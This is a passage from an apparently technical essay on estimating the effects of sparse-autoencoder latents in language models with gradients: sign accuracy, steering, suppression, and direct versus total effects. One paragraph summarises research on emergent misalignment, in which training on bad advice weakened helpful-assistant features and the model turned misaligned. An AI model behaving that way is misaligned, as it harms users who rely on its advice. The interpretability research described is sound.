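The steering results are good evidence that attribution finds useful latents, but they do not directly test its estimates. Attribution estimates how replacing a latent's value in the prompt would change the probability of an existing answer, while the steering experiments make a larger change and measure its effect on new answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the estimate is poor when the gradient is taken on a plateau, and suggest integrated gradients or relevance propagation in that case.

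OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activations fell most after a model was trained on bad advice. Several related to the persona of a helpful assistant, and interventions linked them causally to aligned behaviour. Misalignment can therefore increase because a feature that suppresses it has weakened. The study selected latents by their change in activation, which does not show whether a latent raises or lowers misalignment, so interventions were needed to determine this.

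### Testing the sign and choosing latents

Guo and colleagues tested the signs more directly. They used GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer, on tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing subtraction. They set single latents to zero at every token except the first, then compared the change in the log-probability of the right answer with the change the gradient predicted. Among ablations that had any effect, the two changes had the same sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

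The regression's predictions had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases. The regression used only the last token, so it often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a mismatch. The low rates therefore do not mean that guessing would have been better.

Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent ranked first by a method based on how activations vary with the answer hardly changed that probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the right answer. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how often such a reversal occurs.

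They also steered with latents by different amounts. When the change was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that amount, the measured effect per unit differed from the gradient by more than half for most latents. A derivative can therefore suggest which direction to steer, but the effect of strong steering needs to be tested separately.

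Arad and colleagues choose latents for steering by changing them by a large amount instead of taking a derivative. They distinguish input features, which mostly reflect the tokens that activate them, from output features, which mostly affect what the model writes. One latent in Gemma was active on the word "primary". Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent promoted words for hair, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

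The output score measures how much more probable a latent's associated tokens become when the latent is increased by ten times the largest activation present on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score, and output features were mostly in later layers. On a steering benchmark with Gemma 2 9B, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

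The output score is less suitable for finding suppressing features. A latent's associated tokens usually have almost no probability after a neutral prompt, so a latent that lowers their probability further scores near zero, just like a latent with no effect. A signed slope for a token that is already fairly likely would distinguish the two. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses output gradients together with activations to choose latents. One of its tests transfers the chosen latents' values from one question to another about the same passage and checks whether the model's answer shifts towards the first question's answer.

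### Direct and total effects

A neuron affects the output directly and through later layers. The direct effect is easy to calculate because each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The model then computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final residual stream and that token's vector. Apart from a final normalisation, the dot product of the neuron's vector and a token's vector is therefore the neuron's direct effect on that token's logit, per unit of activation.

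*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses these products to classify neurons. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as whole numbers from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the probability of such a group. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, raising the probability of one part and lowering that of the other.

These labels describe only the direct path, whereas the derivative adds up the effects along all paths. Suppose a suppression neuron has a direct slope of −1.0 on the score for "Paris" against "Rome". If the paths through later layers add 0.7, the total slope is −0.3 and the neuron still suppresses "Paris". If they add 1.3, the total is +0.3, and a small increase in the neuron's activation makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome".

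Later layers sometimes compensate when a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is removed, another can make up for part of the lost effect. It also found that late MLP layers usually lower the logit of the most likely token. For example, a layer might have a large direct effect, adding 2.0 to a logit. If removing it leads another layer to add 1.1 more and a late MLP to subtract 0.6 less, the logit falls by only 0.3.

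*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced some of this compensation to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. When an earlier attention head was ablated, roughly 60% of the neurons hardly changed their direct effect. Some of the others normally lower the model's prediction of the answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. A derivative includes compensation for a small change but misses compensation that begins only after a large one.

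The total slope is the right measure of whether slightly more of a feature raises or lowers the prediction. The direct effect is zero for every feature at an earlier token, because the model computes the next token's logits only from the vector at the last token. For example, latent A at "France" has a total slope of 0.5 but no direct effect.

### What transfers from small classifiers

The chain rule applies to models of any size, as do the warnings about single logits and the distinction between a slope and a contribution. Like ReLU features, SAE latents have a fixed direction because their activations cannot be negative.

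The accuracy of gradients for large changes does not transfer as easily to language models. Gradient times activation predicted the effects of ablations almost perfectly in the sentiment network of Dhamdhere and colleagues, but only a small hidden layer separated that network's filters from its output. In a deep model, a similar estimate can fail badly, as it did for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Estimates for single latents are much better, judging by how often the gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect. This is consistent with Kramár and colleagues, who advise expecting better estimates for small components than for whole layers because replacing a small component usually changes the residual stream less.

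A latent's slope may change sign, unlike the slopes of most filters in the sentiment network, because the latent may affect thousands of different answers and have several slopes within one prompt. The rule for promoting, suppressing and mixed features still works when applied to a defined task, such as naming capitals, with one total slope per prompt. Guo and colleagues point out that an SAE can spread one concept over several latents, so it also makes sense to calculate a joint slope for latents that are usually active together.

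Some corrections for language models have little use in small classifiers. In a ReLU network like the worked example, the logit is made of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and Wang's correction would therefore leave the logit estimates unchanged and would not show when a hidden unit is about to switch on or off. A sweep detects both sharp bends and smooth curves, and for a single latent it needs only a few runs of the language model per prompt.
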